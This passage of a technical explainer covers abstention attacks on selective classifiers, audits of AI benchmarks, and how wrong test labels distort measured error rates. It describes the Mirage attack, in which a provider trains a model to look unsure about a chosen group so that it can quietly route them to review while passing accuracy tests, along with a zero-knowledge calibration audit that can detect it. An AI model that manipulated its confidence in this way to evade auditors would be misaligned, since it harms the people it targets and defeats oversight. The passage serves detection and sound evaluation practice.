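With that allowance, the learner still certifies the security tool as malicious, but the certificate guarantees only that the prediction agrees with the best cutoff, which also misclassifies the tool. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) had already described learners with a similar guarantee. With high probability, they match the best classifier in the class on every example they accept. For an ambiguous file such as the remote-control program,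 even a prediction that matches the best classifier would sometimes be wrong.

### Forcing a learner to abstain

An attacker who can't get a false certificate may settle for an abstention. In the cutoff example, five flips can make the learner abstain on any count the attacker chooses from 41 to 60. If the company lets uncertified files run, an abstention is as good for the attacker as a "benign" verdict. If analysts instead spend ten minutes inspecting each uncertified file, abstaining on 10% of 100,000 files creates almost 1,700 hours of work.

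*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Lorenz and co-authors on attacks that aim to cause this overload through poisoned training data or triggers hidden in the inputs. The paper itself focuses on dishonest providers. For example, a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them could make its model appear unsure about them and send them through a slow review. A security vendor could do the same to a competitor's software.

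The Mirage attack shows that a provider can, in practice, make a model abstain on a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. The network trains as usual outside the group. Inside the group, training pushes the network's probabilities toward equal values but leaves the correct label slightly ahead. With two classes, the target might be 0.6 for the correct label and 0.4 for the other. The model's top predictions stay accurate, so an accuracy test does not detect the attack, but the provider can abstain on the whole group by requiring confidence above 0.6.

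The attack shows up in calibration, because people in the chosen group receive scores near 0.6 although the model is right about them much more often than that. An auditor can look for this gap on a reference dataset, but the provider may not want to reveal its model and could also report false scores. The proposed check uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, so the auditor learns only whether it passed. The provider first commits to a particular model, then proves that this model produced the scores for the reference data and that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every band of confidence.

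The table gives results from Rabanser and colleagues for three tasks. Calibration error is the average gap in percentage points. The proof time for photographs is an estimate.

| Task | Accuracy, before and after the attack | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in the targeted band | Proof time per reference record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 seconds |
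| Income above $50,000 | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 seconds |

In the loan data, the targeted group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. They made up 2.2% of the records, so the average error rose only slightly. The check therefore examines each band separately. It runs quickly for small models, but would take nearly four days with a reference set of 1,000 photographs.

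The reference data must include enough people from the targeted group, or the gap won't show up. A provider that knows what the auditor will test can target a group the test doesn't cover. Failing the check doesn't prove dishonesty, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate.

A robustly-reliable learner's abstentions are easier to check individually. To justify abstaining on a file, the provider can produce two rules from the agreed class that both stay within the budget but classify the file differently. Anyone with the training data can count how many training labels each rule contradicts. The class and the budget must be fixed beforehand, because a provider that can enlarge either could find two such rules for almost any file it wants to avoid judging.

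## What does a measured error rate show when the test labels are wrong too?

Teams usually judge a detector by running it on test files held back from training and counting how often it disagrees with the files' labels. If some labels are wrong, the detector may be right when it disagrees with a label and wrong when it agrees.

Suppose first that test labels flip at random at a rate η, independently of the detector's mistakes. For a detector with clean error e, the disagreement formula from the first section then gives

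measured error = e + η − 2eη.

If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a detector with a true error of 1% has a measured error of 3.9%, and one with a true error of 2% has a measured error of 4.9%. The worse detector makes twice as many mistakes, but its measured error is only about a quarter higher.

A team that knows η can recover the true error as (measured error − η) / (1 − 2η), but the result is very sensitive to η. If the team thinks 2% of labels are wrong and the real figure is 3%, it will estimate the better detector's error at 2% instead of 1%.

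### When the detector repeats the labels' mistakes

Without independence, the calculation needs one more quantity, the share s of files on which the detector and the label are both wrong. With two classes, those files count as agreements, so

measured error = e + η − 2s.

A detector with a measured error of 3.9% on a test set with 3% wrong labels could have a true error anywhere from 0.9% to 6.9%. The true error is 0.9% if the detector is right about every mislabelled file (s = 0) and 6.9% if it repeats every wrong label (s = 3%). A lemma in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) expresses the difference from the independent case as a covariance between the classifier's accuracy and the noise rate.

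A detector's errors and the errors in the test labels are often dependent because the detector learned from the same source that labelled the test files, as when antivirus verdicts supply both the training and test labels. They can also be dependent without a shared source, because files that confuse analysts may also confuse detectors.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, document label errors in a benchmark outside security. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters and memos. Seven student annotators spent about two years checking every label and found about 10.5% of them wrong, yet the best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%.

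About half of the faulty labels are on documents that fit no category, and some are on documents that fit several. But 3.8% of all documents have a wrong label even though a right one was available. If the test documents have the same share, a model that disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels must repeat the wrong label on at least 2.6% of documents. With independent errors, even a perfect classifier would disagree with at least 3.8% of the labels.

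One example is a recurring placeholder page stating that the image isn't available online. Most copies are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set. That prediction counted as correct for the 43 copies that had that label.

Errors can also pass from one test set to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappear in later benchmarks built from it, sometimes in many variants. Good scores on both the old and new benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than good scores on two independent tests.

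### How wrong labels reverse a ranking

Errors in the test labels don't change the expected ranking of two detectors by error rate if they are unrelated to the detectors' mistakes, but related errors can reverse it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 test labels are wrong. Detector A classifies all 300 of those files correctly, while detector B learned from the same labelling source and repeats half of the wrong labels. A is then marked wrong on all 300 files and B on only 150. If the two do equally well on the other files, B's measured error rate is 1.5 percentage points lower, even though A is more accurate.

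| Number of files | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong, label right | 100 | 50 |
| Detector right, label wrong | 300 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 150 |
| True errors | 100 | 200 |
| Measured errors | 400 | 200 |

B makes twice as many real mistakes as A, but its measured error count is half of A's. Repeating only 51 of the 300 wrong labels would have been enough to put B's count below A's, because each repeated error removes one disagreement with the test labels and hides one real mistake. A larger test set with the same kind of label errors would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

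### Why very low false-alarm rates fail first

A small share of wrong labels makes little difference when testing a claim that a detector is wrong 10% of the time, but it can be too large for testing a claim of one false alarm in a thousand. Suppose 10,000 test files are labelled "benign" and 1,000 are labelled "malicious", and 50 files in each group belong in the other. Fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, but a perfect detector would flag the 50 malicious files labelled "benign", so its measured false-alarm rate would be 0.5%.

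Another detector flags only ten files labelled "benign", for a measured rate of 0.1%. All ten may be malware, in which case the detector may have no false alarms. Or all ten may be harmless, and the detector may also flag the 50 harmless files labelled "malicious", which count as successful detections in the test. That would make 60 false alarms, or 0.6%. In the earlier example with 1 malicious file in 1,000, a rate of 0.6% instead of 0.1% would cut the share of alarms that are real from about half to about one in seven.

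To settle the question, experts need to check every file the detector flagged, whatever its label, because these include all the false alarms. Here that means checking at most 1,010 files instead of 11,000. Checking only the ten apparent false alarms would miss the 50 hidden ones.

### Confident learning and the 2021 audit

Checking every label is expensive, so researchers look for ways to find the doubtful ones. Confident learning, the method of Northcutt and colleagues, compares each label with a model's predictions:

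1. Train a model on part of the data and predict label probabilities for the rest, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as probably mislabelled if the model's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
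4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag about that many of the most doubtful examples.

The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the model gives files labelled "malicious" an average probability of 0.8 of being malicious, and files labelled "benign" an average probability of 0.95 of being benign. A file labelled "benign" with a 0.85 probability of being malicious then counts as probably mislabelled, but a file labelled "malicious" with a 0.85 probability of being benign does not, because 0.85 is above the first average and below the second.

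*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used datasets. Five crowdworkers judged each flagged example that was checked, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

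The workers confirmed label errors in 2,916 of ImageNet's 50,000 images (5.8%). Experts then reviewed random samples and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the set, this raised the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20%.

Much of the difference depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the errors the experts found among unflagged images, both the recorded label and an alternative applied. If these cases don't count as errors, the experts' figures imply a rate of about 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) also counts a label as right if its object appears among others, and gets 11.1% using a later relabelling of the same images. A second relabelling gives 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images.

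Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images that had been mislabelled. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 once originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

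Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely. The way they chose the images may also explain part of the reversal. They used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag images, and people then confirmed the alternative labels it proposed, so the selection favoured ResNet-50 and probably related models.

Confident learning also works poorly when the model has learned the labellers' mistakes, which is when the measured error is most misleading. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on RVL-CDIP's labels is confident in the wrong ones, so its predictions don't show which labels are wrong.

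### Three audits of AI benchmarks in 2026

Benchmarks for AI systems often score answers automatically, using an answer key or a program as the label. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if the repaired program passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required either details of one particular solution or functions that the problem description didn't mention.

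That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning contained information from the software's release notes. Independence can therefore also fail when familiarity with the original project helps a model match a test's quirks.

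OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the 731 public problems and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. A review by AI agents with a final human judgment found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of all the problems. A review by five engineers per problem found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

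Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. The best system passed 80.3% of the problems, so even on the lower count, at least 7.7% of the set consists of broken problems that it passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's estimate, from auditing the whole set, that 15% to 24% of the problems are unsolvable. That range leaves out problems whose tests are too lenient, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's estimate.

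FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, originally had 350 difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, after a human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

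The table compares these audits with those of ImageNet and RVL-CDIP.

| Test set | How reviewers chose items | Faulty share of those items | Faulty share found in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 of 50,000 flagged by confident learning | 54% | 5.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 that o3 didn't consistently solve | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 flagged by an automated filter | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) | 27.4%, 34.1% |
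| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of all 350, then human review | 42% | 42% |
| RVL-CDIP | All 400,000 | 10.5% | 10.5% |

### Why hard items have more faults

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified applies only to problems on which o3 struggled. A model that answers an item correctly still fails it if the label is wrong, so selecting items that models fail also selects for faulty labels.

Guo measured this effect with 66 image classifiers and the relabelled ImageNet images. All 66 failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. In a typical 1,000 images, 111 have wrong labels, and all the classifiers fail on about 38, of which about 23 are mislabelled. Applying the 61% rate to all 1,000 images would give 610 wrong labels instead of 111. Correcting only the images that every classifier fails on would leave about 88 wrong labels.

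In SWE-bench Verified, reviewers confirmed faults in 82 of the 138 problems they examined, or 59.4%. Applying that rate to all 500 problems would give 297 faulty ones, but the selection left out problems that models pass. The other 362 may contain faults too, especially tests that are too lenient, since those make a problem easier to pass.

Careful selection by people can keep label errors from becoming concentrated. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but annotators then picked out the clear ones. Guo checked 140 of its images and found wrong labels on 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself.

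### What each remedy certifies

The most dependable remedy is to have experts relabel a random subset of the test files and measure the detector's error on those. This requires no assumption about how the original labels went wrong. If the detector makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 relabelled files, its clean error is between about 1.2% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence. The relabelled files can also serve as the audit sample for estimating the noise rate.

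The certificate depends on the accuracy of the experts' labels. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated the error rate of RVL-CDIP's training labels from a sample of 16,000 documents. Their full review found a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, a larger difference than chance would explain. They suspect that annotators recognise some errors only after seeing many similar documents.

Relabelling only the files on which a detector disagrees with the label takes less work but introduces a bias. Experts who review detector A's 400 disagreements find 300 wrong labels and correctly count 100 errors for A. When they review detector B's 200 disagreements, they find 150 wrong labels and count only 50 errors, although B made 200. They never review the 150 files on which B and the label are both wrong, so B still appears to be the better detector.

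From this review, the team can certify a lower bound on B's error rate, because experts confirmed 50 of B's errors. If the team also knows that at most 300 labels are wrong, no more than 150 wrong labels remain hidden, so B's true error rate is between 0.5% and 2%.

Guo shows the size of this bias on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that a model misclassified. Accepting the newly found labels alongside the old ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points. Accepting only the new labels, and only counting images that contained a recognised object, raised it by 1.0 point. Under this second scoring, the model gained credit for some apparent errors but lost credit for answers that had matched a wrong label.

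A rise in scores after suspect items are removed doesn't confirm that the items were faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average scores rose on all five benchmarks when the tasks its auditors flagged were left out. Removing unfair tasks would raise scores, but so would removing tasks that are merely hard.

To decide which of two detectors, A and B, is better, a team can have experts relabel every file on which the detectors disagree. If there are only two classes, the detectors are both right or both wrong on every other file, so those files can't affect the difference in their error rates. If A is wrong on 100 files and B is wrong on 200 others, they disagree on those 300 files, and the experts will find 100 errors by A and 200 by B. This certifies the ranking on this test set, but not either detector's error rate.

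For benchmarks too large to relabel, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a procedure in which models flag doubtful labels and people decide whether to change them. This leaves errors among the unflagged items unmeasured, and the paper suggests also reviewing a random sample of those items. When the experts reviewed such a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, the estimated error rate more than tripled.

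A team that can't relabel anything can still report an error interval that accounts for label mistakes. If the team has good reason to believe that at most 3% of the test labels are wrong, a measured error of 3.9% on 10,000 files gives an interval for the true error of about 0.5% to 7.3%. Most of that width comes from the 3% limit. Sampling error adds only about 0.4 points on each side, so collecting more test files labeled the same way barely narrows the interval. The interval holds even if an attacker chose which test labels to corrupt, as long as the 3% limit is right.

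If 3% of the test labels are wrong, two detectors' measured error rates can each be off by up to 3 points in opposite directions, so when the measured gap is below 6 points, the detector that scores better could be the worse one. Larson and Leach note that two successive versions of one model family differ by only 0.19 points on RVL-CDIP, where about 10.5% of labels are wrong. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items have errors in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. It concludes that BIRD's ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20, although the paper's noise model may overstate the uncertainty.
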